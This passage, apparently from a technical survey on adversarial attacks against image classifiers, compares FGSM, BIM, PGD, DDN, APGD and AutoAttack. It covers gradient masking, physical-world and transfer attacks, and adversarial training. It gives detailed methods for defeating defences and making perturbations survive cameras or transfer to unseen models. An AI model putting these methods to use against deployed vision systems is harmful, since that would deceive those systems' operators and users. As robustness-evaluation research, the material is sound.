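Scionis and colleagues, several of whom also wrote AttackBench, keep its score but criticise its focus on single attacks. AttackBench gives every attack the same number of passes, even though some stop improving after 100 or 200. Scionis and colleagues instead combine attacks into teams and divide the passes unevenly among them. In L2, a team with 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack, the standard combination of four attacks, on 12 of 13 defended networks, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566. The greedy selection left DDN out of the L2 team (see the section on DDN), but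 this does not contradict DDN's high individual score.

Other recent papers compare success rates at fixed budgets. In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduce the Sequential Difference Maximization attack and argue that PGD optimizes the wrong objective. PGD raises the cross-entropy loss by lowering the true class's probability, but the label changes only when another class becomes more probable. In one of their examples, PGD lowered the true class's probability to 30%, but the strongest wrong class reached only 20%, so the attack failed despite a loss of 1.196. Another attack succeeded with a lower loss, 1.057, because it raised a wrong class to 57%, above the true class's 35%.

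SDM first lowers the true class's probability, as PGD does. It then lowers the probabilities of the competing wrong classes one after another, so that the probability collects in a single wrong class. The table gives success rates on a CIFAR-10 network with four kinds of adversarial training, at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and with 500 steps per attack. APGD's 500 steps were split into ten runs of 50.

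| Training method | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | APGD | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with PGD | 56.6% | 56.3% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| MART | 48.5% | 53.7% | 49.4% | 54.4% |
| HAT | 46.9% | 50.6% | 47.7% | 52.9% |
| LOAT | 45.1% | 49.3% | 46.0% | 51.0% |

APGD's adaptive steps gained less than one percentage point over PGD. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which Liu and colleagues confined to the same budget, gained about four to five points on three of the networks, possibly because its loss compares logits instead of using cross-entropy. But at an L2 budget of 1.0, it did worse than PGD in every test.

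In Liu and colleagues' tests, APGD had a higher success rate than SDM in 12 of 24 combinations of dataset, norm and budget, although they say SDM was the strongest attack at every budget they tried. All 12 were at the larger budgets, and APGD led by about half a percentage point or less. SDM's advantage was greater at small budgets. An earlier paper on the attack, *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025), reports that SDM led PGD with 1,000 steps by an average of 3.5 percentage points.

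Neither SDM paper changes AttackBench's ranking of the smallest perturbations, and the 2026 experiments did not include DDN, BIM or FGSM. The papers do raise a question about DDN, which also takes its direction from the cross-entropy gradient. DDN may therefore lower the true class's probability without making any single wrong class more probable than the true one, and would then produce a larger perturbation than necessary.

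*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) reports a small test outside image classification in which the three fixed-budget attacks ranked in the order usually expected, with average success rates of 44.6% for PGD, 40.2% for BIM and 33.1% for FGSM. ART's attacks had the highest average success rate of the libraries tested, at 48.5% compared with 43.8% for Foolbox. ART's poor results in AttackBench are therefore a reason to check each implementation rather than avoid the whole library.

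## When does a failed attack not show that a model is robust?

A failed attack shows only that one search, with one group of settings, did not find an adversarial example, although one may exist. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) points out that each attack gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. If DDN fools a network with a perturbation of L2 length 1.9, the smallest perturbation cannot be longer than 1.9, but it may be much shorter. Robust accuracy measured with an attack can therefore be too high but never too low.

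How much a failed attack overstates a model's robustness depends on why it failed. The search may have been too crude, or the network may have masked gradients, which give an attack little or no useful information even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

### Gradients that vanish

The cross-entropy gradient shrinks as a network becomes more confident. This alone has little effect on the four attacks, because FGSM, BIM and PGD use only the gradient's sign and DDN normalises the gradient. But the attacks can fail when the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

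In 32-bit arithmetic, the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit leads the others by about 17. The true class's logit then no longer contributes to the gradient, and the attack can only push the wrong classes' logits up. At a lead of roughly 100, the wrong classes' probabilities also round to zero, which makes the whole gradient zero. FGSM then returns the original image, and DDN can't normalise the gradient to get a step direction.

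Defensive distillation, an early defence, made a network's highest logit exceed the others by a large margin. It divides the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before the softmax during training, and removes the division when the network is used. At a temperature of 100, a gap of 3 between the divided logits during training becomes a gap of 300 in use.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that FGSM failed on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, while the paper's own Boundary Attack succeeded on both. This decision-based attack uses only the predicted label. It starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. On MNIST, distillation raised the attack's median squared change per pixel value from 0.0036 to 0.0042, equivalent to L2 lengths of about 1.7 and 1.8. On CIFAR-10, the L2 length rose from about 0.13 to 0.20, a larger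 relative increase but still a very small perturbation.

An attacker can avoid this kind of saturation by using a loss based on differences between logits, which is one reason Pintor and colleagues chose such a loss for FMN. This loss doesn't help if the saturation occurs inside the network. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* gives the example of a network whose training pushes its sigmoid units towards the flat ends of their range, where their derivatives almost vanish.

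### Gradients that are missing or random

Some defences contain a step with no useful derivative. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. A small change to a pixel at 0.2 doesn't affect the output, so the derivative with respect to that pixel is zero, even though raising the pixel past 0.5 might change the label. All four attacks fail against this network unless the attacker changes how the gradient is calculated.

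The usual fix is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Rony and colleagues describe it as running the real model forwards but approximating the gradient in the backward pass. In the rounding example, the attacker could compute the backward pass as if the network left pixels unchanged.

Other defences add randomness, for example by resizing each image by a random amount, so the gradient differs from one pass to the next. FGSM relies on a single noisy gradient, while the iterative attacks average out some of the noise over many steps. With DDN, a single chance misclassification also shortens the perturbation, and the attack may end with an image that the network classifies correctly on the next pass. Attackers can average the gradient over several passes and test each final image repeatedly.

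### Searches that go wrong

An attack can also fail when the gradients are good. As the earlier examples showed, BIM and PGD need a suitable step size and enough steps. DDN can run out of iterations before its perturbation is long enough to succeed. With DDN's default settings, the perturbation's length cannot exceed 1.63 after 10 iterations or 2.65 after 20.

Software that returns only the last image of a BIM or PGD run can also report a failure when the model misclassified an earlier image. DDN avoids this by returning the misclassified image closest to the original.

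| Cause of failure | FGSM | BIM and PGD | DDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny gradient | little effect | little effect with sign or normalised steps | little effect |
| Zero gradient | does not move | BIM does not move; PGD's random start may help | no direction to follow |
| Random gradient | one noisy step | noise partly averages out | noise, and possible false successes |
| Poor step size | no way to adjust | can jump over or fall short | fixed schedule may not suit the image |
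| Too few steps | always has only one | stops early | length may stay too short |
| Last image returned | no other image exists | can hide a success | returns the best image |

DDN's normalised step therefore solves the problem of gradient size, but it cannot make a wrong direction right.

### The MNIST network that seemed robust in L2

Mądry's group trained its public MNIST network against L∞ PGD with a budget of 0.3. The network's accuracy stayed near 89% under the group's strongest L∞ attack. The group also tested the network with L2 PGD and reported in an early version of its paper that accuracy was still "quite good" for perturbations of length 4.5.

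Mądry and colleagues noted that perturbations of this size could confuse a person. A perturbation with a length of only about 1.4 is typically enough to fool an undefended MNIST network.

In the revised paper, Mądry and colleagues conclude that L2 PGD had overestimated the network's robustness. The attack took 100 normalised steps, each 2.5% of the budget, which together were enough to reach the edge of the allowed region from anywhere inside it. It still could not find adversarial examples at an L2 distance of 4.5. The Boundary Attack, with 2,000 steps, showed that the network was much less robust than the PGD results had indicated, though still more robust than one with standard training.

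Rony and colleagues attacked the released network with three minimum-norm attacks:

| Attack | Success rate | Median L2 | Accuracy at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 91.6% | 5.29 | 93.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 2.11 | 73.0% |
| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 99.6% | 1.90 | 69.9% |
| Smallest success of the three | 100% | 1.83 | 67.3% |

At a length of 2.0, the combined attacks cut accuracy to 38.6%. An evaluator who had used only DeepFool would have reported 93.1% accuracy at a length of 1.5, almost 26 points too high. Even DDN, the strongest of the three attacks, missed adversarial examples within that length for 2.6% of the images.

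DDN and L2 PGD both normalise their steps, so normalisation cannot explain why DDN did so much better. DDN's early steps are far longer, at about 1 compared with 0.11 for PGD at a budget of 4.5. DDN also adjusts the length of its perturbation and ran for ten times as many steps. The results do not show how much each of these differences contributed.

### Why the gradients misled L2 attacks

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) gives the best explanation. It builds on an earlier observation by Mądry and colleagues that only three of the 32 filters in the network's first layer contribute much, and that each of these acts as a threshold on single pixels. A filter's output is zero until the pixel value passes the threshold, and then rises in proportion to the excess. In one released version of the network, two filters have a threshold of 0.3,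 with slopes of about 0.6 and 1.34, and the third has a threshold of 0.7 and a slope of about 0.86.

Most MNIST pixels are black (x = 0). An L∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, where all three filters still output zero. It can lower a white pixel only to 0.7, which does not switch off any filter before the edge of the budget. The loss is therefore flat but smooth within the budget, and L∞ PGD can follow its gradient.

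An L2 attack can concentrate its changes on a few pixels. With a perturbation of length 2.0, it can raise 16 black pixels to 0.5, because √(16 × 0.5²) = 2. The first two filters then output 0.12 and 0.27 for each of those pixels. But the derivative of both filters is zero until a pixel passes 0.3, so the gradient gives almost no indication of which black pixels to raise.

Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around individual digits and found sharp steps where this explanation predicts them. The gradient-free attacks had found adversarial examples in directions at right angles to those PGD searched.

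They also reject an earlier explanation, that the network's gradients are very small, because it does not explain why gradient attacks work well under L∞. The normalised steps in Mądry's L2 attack are another reason to doubt it, since they remove the effect of gradient size.

To measure the masking, Tramèr and Boneh trained their own copy of the network and attacked 1,000 test digits at an L2 budget of 2.0. PGD took 100 steps from each of 40 starts. The table shows the accuracy that remained:

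| Training | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Boundary Attack | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.0% | 10.4% | 31.0% | 8.5% |
| L∞ PGD | 78.1% | 78.4% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| L2 PGD | 74.7% | 74.5% | 81.7% | 71.8% |

The L∞-trained network is barely more robust in L2 than the undefended one, although PGD alone makes it look slightly more robust than the network trained for L2. Forty restarts did not reveal this, and neither did adding the Carlini–Wagner attack, which depends on the same gradients. Under L∞, PGD left 91.1% accuracy, lower than the 98.5% left by a decision-based attack, so there was no sign of gradient masking in the norm used for training.

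The 38.6% that Rony's group measured at 2.0 is probably still too high, because all three of the group's attacks use gradients. The comparison with 11.3% is only suggestive, since the Carlini–Wagner attack did much worse on the copy than on the released network, and the copy may mask its gradients more strongly. Better evidence comes from *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), which tested a released version. Its attack searched up to 500 of the network's linear regions from each of five starting points. The network seemed highly robust under gradient attacks, but this search showed that it was only slightly less vulnerable than the undefended version.

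*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also links threshold filters to poor results against decision-based attacks. Changing the relative step sizes of the PGD attacks used in training reduced the number of these filters and improved accuracy against decision-based attacks. But the paper notes that a network with more sparse filters can sometimes do better than one with fewer, so the number of filters does not reliably predict robustness.

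### A CIFAR-10 network with misleading gradients

AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, includes a CIFAR-10 network with a different kind of masking. The network uses a k-winners-take-all activation, which keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, making the output jump. The gradient is correct at the point where the attack computes it but may be useless a short distance away.

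The table shows AttackBench's L2 optimality scores, where 100 is best. FAB (the fast adaptive boundary attack) is a minimum-norm attack that repeatedly approximates the decision boundary as flat.

| Attack | Undefended network | Network with masked gradients |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, AdvLib | 96.8 | 95.8 |
| APGD, original code | 97.9 | 92.8 |
| DDN | 98.0 | 83.2 |
| FAB, AdvLib | 96.9 | 1.2 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | 67.2 | 0.9 |

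DeepFool fooled the masked network on every image and FAB on 98.2% of them, but their perturbations were so long that both attacks scored close to zero. Both use the gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary, and on this network that estimate is badly wrong. DDN uses only the gradient's direction and finds the perturbation's length by checking the label, which may be why it performed much better.

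APGD's advantage over DDN probably comes mainly from its adaptive steps. Its original code used cross-entropy, as DDN does, and still led by 9.6 points. AdvLib's version, which uses a logit-based loss by default, added another three points. AttackBench searches repeatedly over budgets, which gives APGD several attempts per image, but BIM and PGD got the same extra attempts and did no better than DDN. APGD's score also depends on the implementation, since the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox version scored only 52.8.

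### Adaptive steps and a different loss

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced APGD in 2020 to remove the need to choose a step size. It starts with a step of twice the budget. At set points in the run, if the loss has risen in too few of the recent steps or the best loss has stopped improving, APGD halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. Each step also carries over part of the previous step's movement.

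Croce and Hein also proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. With the logits in descending order, z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ z₃, and a correctly classified image, it is

DLR = −(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

For logits of 10, 7 and 4, the DLR loss is −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at −0.5, while cross-entropy falls from 0.051 to zero in computer arithmetic. Scaling up the logits, as a distilled network does, therefore cannot block an attack that uses DLR. But the attack still needs useful gradients of the logits, so DLR would not have solved the threshold problem on MNIST.

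### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings: APGD with cross-entropy loss, targeted APGD with a version of the DLR loss, targeted FAB, and Square Attack. Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

The variety of attacks in an evaluation matters more than their number. Pintor and colleagues warn that most attacks are small variations on one technique and tend to fail together. They cite a defence built from a diverse ensemble of networks, where projected-gradient attacks all failed in a similar way. Adding BIM to an evaluation that uses PGD does little to guard against being misled by masked gradients, because both attacks rely on the input gradient, as does DDN.

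### Indicators that an attack has failed

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues proposed a more diagnostic approach in *Indicators of attack failure* (2022). They look for six warning signs:

- The gradient is zero or otherwise unusable.
- The model's output is unstable because of randomness.
- The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a different image.
- The loss was still improving when the attack stopped.
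- An attack made on a substitute model works there but not on the target.
- The attack fails even without a limit on distortion.

Each sign suggests a remedy. If the gradient is unusable, the attacker can use a differentiable approximation or another loss. If the outputs are random, the attacker can use averaging, and if the loss is still improving, more steps or a better step size can help. Even when none of the six signs appears, a failed attack does not prove that the model is robust.

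Another check is whether any classifier could achieve the reported accuracy. Mądry and colleagues criticise an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.7 after testing its defence only with FGSM. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be that accurate.

### Evaluation advice in 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 version of AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues recommend combining attacks, because each misses some adversarial examples that others find. They also argue for measuring robust accuracy at a range of distortion limits rather than just one, and for saving the best image found during a run. In their tests, AdvLib, Foolbox and the attacks' original code generally did better than other implementations, although no library was best for every attack.

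To combine minimum-norm attacks, an evaluator runs each one on the same image and keeps the shortest successful perturbation. With fixed-budget attacks, an image counts as vulnerable if any attack succeeds within the budget.

The L2 attack team that Scionis and colleagues assembled in 2026 contains only gradient attacks, and one of them, ALMA, did badly on AttackBench's masked network. An evaluator who suspects gradient masking should therefore add a gradient-free attack, such as Square Attack or the Boundary Attack, and adapt at least one gradient attack to the defence being tested.

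## What does an attacker lose by keeping the perturbation small?

A minimum-norm attack leaves the image only just inside the misclassified region. The image fools the attacked model if the model receives it unchanged. The correct label may return if noise, a camera or file compression alters the image first, or if the attacker sends it to a different model.

The classifier with 100 inputs from the section on distortions illustrates both risks. Its score is 10.9 − 10δ₁ − (δ₂ + … + δ₁₀₀), and the label is wrong when the score is negative. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every input shifts the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05 × √199, or about 0.71. Suppose also that a second classifier differs only in giving the first input a weight of 9 instead of 10.

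| Perturbation | L2 length | Score | Chance that noise restores the label | Score on the other classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN's best | 0.773 | just below 0 | about 50% | 0.55 |
| BIM stopped at its first success | 1.200 | −2.2 | 0.1% | −2.1 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 3.000 | −21.8 | practically zero | −21.5 |

DDN's perturbation doesn't fool the other classifier, but making it 6% longer would fool both. The smallest L∞ perturbation also fails on the other classifier, with a score of 0.1, so the choice of norm does not explain the failure.

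Rounding to whole grey levels is less of a problem than the changes a camera or a website makes to a picture, which an attacker rarely knows in advance. The attacker can foresee rounding, and DDN can round its images in every iteration.

### The printed-photo experiment

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed. They printed clean and adversarial ImageNet pictures on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone, without carefully controlling the lighting or angle. Software then cropped each picture and passed it to Inception v3, the network they had attacked. They used 102 images for each combination of attack and budget.

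They measured the damage with the destruction rate:

d = (successful adversarial images that the network classifies correctly after the transformation) / (all successful adversarial images)

An adversarial image counts as successful if the network labels the clean version correctly and the adversarial version wrongly.

The group ran the experiment on random images and again on images chosen because the digital attack had worked confidently. For the chosen images, the network gave its wrong label a probability of at least 0.8, and the true label was not among its top five. The table gives the destruction rates, with ε in grey levels:

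| Attack | Images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | random | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| FGSM | chosen | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| BIM | random | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| BIM | chosen | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Least likely class | random | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |
| Least likely class | chosen | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

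For FGSM, the destruction rate on random images rose from 12.5% to 61.1% as the budget shrank from 16 grey levels to 2. Kurakin's group suggests that destruction rates differ between attacks at the same budget because iterative attacks use subtler perturbations, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy.

The results for the chosen images support this. Confident errors survived the photo better than average for FGSM but worse than average for BIM. The group concludes that iterative attacks often reach high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations" of pixel values, which the photo destroys.

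Photographing the images reversed the ranking of FGSM and the least-likely-class attack. On random images at ε = 16, FGSM left 36.3% accuracy on the digital files, and the least-likely-class attack left 1.0%. On the photos, FGSM left 36.4% and the least-likely-class attack left 60.0%.

The FGSM and BIM rates for random images at ε = 16 are based on only about 50 successful attacks each, so small differences in the table mean little. Photographing the images also caused some errors by itself, which makes the destruction rates slightly too low. The attacks did not account for the camera, and the group notes that an attack designed for it could do better.

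### Blur, noise and compression

Kurakin's group also applied transformations one at a time to 1,000 images at ε = 16. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and BIM examples and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class examples. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80–90% for the iterative attacks. No transformation destroyed every adversarial example, and FGSM's again survived most often.

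A likely reason is that a brightness change shifts all pixels together and preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blur averages those differences away, and JPEG discards much of the fine detail where an iterative perturbation lies.

Compression is still a poor defence against an attacker who expects it. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) finds that attacks which include the compression step in their calculations are consistently more effective. The paper also examined the input space surrounding each of 100 correctly classified images. As JPEG quality fell, the network assigned less of that space to the true class, and the decision boundary moved closer to the image. So although compression can erase a perturbation computed without it, it can also make the image easier to attack when the attacker accounts for it.

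### Transfer to unseen models

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a model other than the one the attacker used to make it. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, relate transfer to the angle θ between the input gradients of the substitute and the target. If g is the target's input gradient, a step of L2 length ε along the substitute's gradient raises the target's loss by approximately

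ε‖g‖₂ cos θ

If the substitute model's gradient is at 60 degrees to the target's, a perturbation along it must be twice as long as one along the target's own gradient to have the same effect. Demontis's group adds that a model with an irregular loss surface makes a poor substitute, because the attack can stop at a peak that exists only in that model. They used attacks that maximise confidence within a perturbation budget because, they argue, confident errors transfer better than minimum-distance ones.

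Early experiments seemed to favour FGSM. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin's group made adversarial examples on one copy of Inception v3 and tested them on a separately trained copy and on Inception v4, at ε = 16. The transfer rate is the share of successful examples that also fool the target:

| Attack | Error rate on the attacked copy | Transfer rate, other copy | Transfer rate, Inception v4 | Error rate on the other copy, all images |
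|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 47% | 52% |
| BIM | 78% | 46% | 33% | 51% |
| Least likely class | 100% | 13% | 9% | 32% |

The group tentatively suggests that iterative attacks overfit, meaning they exploit details of one network's weights. But the two attacks caused almost the same number of errors on the other copy, because BIM offset its lower transfer rate by more often fooling the network used to create its examples.

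Raising ε from 8 to 16 increased the number of successes on the attacked network by less than 1%, but increased the number that transferred to other networks by more than 20%. An attack that stops at the smallest successful distortion gives up the gain in transfer.

### Momentum and later transfer attacks

Dong, Liao and colleagues found a way to keep BIM's strength without its poor transfer. Their method, MI-FGSM, adds momentum, a running total of past gradients:

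g⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = μg⁽ᵗ⁾ + ∇ₓJ(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)‖₁

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(g⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾)

MI-FGSM gave the best results with μ = 1, which adds up all the normalised gradients. If a pixel's normalised gradients over three steps are 3, 2 and −1, BIM moves the pixel up twice and then down. The running totals are 3, 5 and 4, so MI-FGSM moves it up all three times.

Examples made on Inception v3 at ε = 16 fooled Inception v4 on 28.2% of images with FGSM, 22.8% with BIM and 48.8% with MI-FGSM. BIM's examples transferred less well as the number of steps grew from one to ten, while MI-FGSM's transfer rate stayed high. Across the 12 pairings of four ordinarily trained networks, FGSM transferred better than BIM in ten, and MI-FGSM transferred better than both in all 12.

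Dong's group argues that steadier directions help MI-FGSM escape peaks peculiar to one network. They also suggest that it transfers better partly because steadier steps produce a perturbation with a larger L2 norm, which distorts the image more.

Attacking several networks at once also reduces overfitting. When adversarial examples built against three networks together were tested on a fourth, Inception v3, FGSM succeeded on 45.7% of images, BIM on 72.1% and MI-FGSM on 87.9%. BIM's disadvantage against FGSM therefore came from fitting a single model, not from taking many steps.

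The most extensive recent comparison comes from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, who reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks. They made examples on ResNet-50 at ε = 16/255 and tested them on seven other ordinarily trained networks and five defences. The averages below leave out ResNet-50 itself:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (attacked) | VGG-16 | ViT | Average over 12 unseen models |
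|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| BIM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 33.1% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 75.7% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 90.4% |

VGG-16 is a convolutional network like ResNet-50, while ViT is a vision transformer, which has a very different design. MEF searches for flat peaks, where the loss also stays high for nearby images. OPS computes gradients under many random changes to the image and its transformations. Both methods give the perturbation some room for error, which a minimum-norm attack removes.

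The old rule that one-step examples transfer better than iterative ones still holds for plain BIM in this benchmark, but the one-step attack and BIM both transfer far less well than the best iterative methods. All the attacks had the same large L∞ budget, so the results do not show how small a transferable perturbation can be.

### Adversarially trained substitutes

The success of a transfer attack depends on the substitute model as well as the attack method. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) argues that most evaluations understate transfer attacks because they use only undefended substitutes. In its game-theoretic model, an attacker who could choose either a defended or an undefended substitute caused an expected loss of accuracy about 3.7 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 times as large on ImageNet as an attacker limited to an undefended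 one.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that examples made on adversarially trained networks lowered accuracy more than those made on standard networks, whether the target was adversarially trained or standard. The difference was most striking on adversarially trained targets, which resisted examples made on standard networks but not those made on other adversarially trained networks.

### DDN at the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

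DDN's best-known competition result seems to contradict the case against small perturbations. Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann, two of DDN's creators, won first place for untargeted attacks at the NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where attackers could not see the target's weights, gradients or class probabilities.

The contest described in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020) rewarded small perturbations and let attackers check them. An attack could submit up to 1,000 altered versions of each image to the target and see the predicted labels. The score was the median L2 distortion. In the 2017 contest, which Dong's group won with MI-FGSM, attackers could not query the targets and had to work within a fixed L∞ budget.

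The winning 2018 entry worked as follows:

1. Run DDN and the one-step L2 attack on each of 11 substitute models.
2. Keep only the direction of each perturbation, δ/‖δ‖₂.
3. Try increasing lengths in that direction on the real target until its label changes, then narrow down the length with a binary search.
4. Take the shortest successful perturbation and refine it with the Boundary Attack.

The entry therefore discarded the perturbation length that DDN had found on the substitutes and measured a new one on the target. The result shows that DDN can supply useful directions, but it does not show that DDN's smallest perturbations transfer unaided. How much DDN contributed is also unclear, because the one-step attack, the range of substitutes and the final refinement all helped.

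Six of the 11 substitutes had some form of adversarial training, four of them with DDN. Rony and Hafemann considered the choice of substitutes critical. In an example they plotted, the direction from an adversarially trained ResNet-101 needed a much smaller perturbation to reach the target's decision boundary than the direction from a normally trained one. That target was also adversarially trained, which may have favoured the similar substitute. But the teams in second and third place also used adversarially trained substitutes.

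The same approach came third for targeted attacks, where it often failed to find an adversarial image. When it failed, the entry returned a training image of the target class.

### When the smallest distortion is the wrong aim

Minimizing distortion is a sensible aim when the attacked model will receive the exact image, as in a robustness test, or when the attacker can query the target and adjust the size of the perturbation. It is the wrong aim when the image must survive a camera or unknown processing, or fool an unseen model without querying it first.

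An attacker in that position can still limit the distortion but require a safety margin. The Carlini–Wagner attack sets this margin with a parameter, κ, and seeks a perturbation that makes a wrong class's logit exceed the true class's by at least κ. In the linear example, the smallest L2 length becomes (10.9 + κ)/√199. With κ = 5 it is 1.13, which is 46% longer than the minimum without a margin but much shorter than FGSM's 3.0. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would then have to cause a seven-standard-deviation shift in the score to restore the label.

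A margin on one model does not prevent overfitting to that model, as BIM's confident but fragile photos showed. To address this, an attack described in *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on people, makes the perturbation on one group of models and, for each image, chooses the smallest budget that still fools a second group not used to make it.

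## How does training on each attack's examples change the distortion needed?

In adversarial training, the defender uses one of these attacks to make adversarial examples against the current network, updates the weights so that the network classifies the examples correctly, and repeats this throughout training. On CIFAR-10, this can raise the typical L2 distortion that an attack needs from about 0.12 to 0.82. But the gain depends on the attack used in training, and training with FGSM can produce a network that resists only FGSM and similar one-step attacks.

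### The min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues express the goal of adversarial training as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max J(x + δ, y; θ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

θ is the network's weights, and the average is over the training images. The defender uses the attack for the inner maximisation, which is the fixed-budget problem from the first section. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. For each batch (a small group of images), the defender runs the attack, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

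Danskin's theorem supports this procedure. If the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, a weight update that lowers the loss at that point also lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly for a ReLU network under PGD, but Mądry's group found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

For logistic regression, the inner problem has an exact solution. An L∞ attack lowers the true class's score z by at most ε‖w‖₁, so, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed, adversarial training minimises

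log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − z))

The label changes when ε reaches z/‖w‖₁, so training can increase the distortion needed by finding weights that give a high score z with a small ‖w‖₁.

A deep network can also lower its training loss without becoming robust, because its gradients may stop leading the attack to the worst perturbation. For example, FGSM fails at every budget on the curved two-input classifier from the section on distortions, although an adversarial example exists at an L∞ distortion of 0.41. FGSM training would therefore have no error to correct there. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that training with one-step attacks has a degenerate solution of this kind, in which a linear approximation of the loss is no longer reliable.

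### Training with FGSM

Goodfellow's group trained a maxout network on MNIST, giving equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on their FGSM versions, which they recomputed as the network changed. At ε = 0.25, this cut the network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86% to 90%, so the improvement depended on the direction of the perturbation.

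This test used the same one-step attack as the training. Kurakin and colleagues also tested iterative attacks, on an ImageNet network that they had trained with one-step examples aimed at the least likely class. They drew ε at random for each image, up to 16 grey levels, because training at one fixed ε gave robustness only at that value. The table shows top-1 accuracy:

| Test attack | ε | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
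|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | 2 | 30.8% | 73.5% |
| One step, least likely class | 16 | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| BIM | 2 | 31.4% | 30.0% |
| BIM | 16 | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 2 | 23.3% | 29.1% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 16 | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The one-step attack now failed on most images even at 16 grey levels, while BIM still fooled the network on most images at two.

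Mądry's group found the same weakness on smaller datasets. Networks trained with FGSM at large budgets overfitted to its examples and had no robustness against PGD. The loss is often close to linear at small budgets, so FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD there and is reasonable to train with.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin's group trained an ImageNet network on FGSM examples, the network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly but 86% to 89% of FGSM images. They call this label leaking, because FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, which can reveal the label to the network.

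In the three-pixel classifier, for example, FGSM changes the pixels in the directions (−, +, −) if the image belongs to the class with the positive score, and (+, −, +) if it belongs to the other class. A network that can detect these patterns can determine the label from the perturbation alone, without using the original image.

The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, whose perturbations are probably less predictable. Kurakin's group therefore recommends replacing the true label in FGSM with the network's own prediction, or targeting another class. This makes a one-step test more reliable, but it doesn't make the network resist BIM, as the table shows.

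### Catastrophic overfitting and the random start

FGSM training often works at first and then fails abruptly, with accuracy under PGD dropping to zero. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting. In a CIFAR-10 run in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), it happened around epoch 23, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so a defender who checked only FGSM would have seen a large improvement.

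Wong and colleagues proposed starting the FGSM step from a random point within the budget. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD from ten random starts:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 min |
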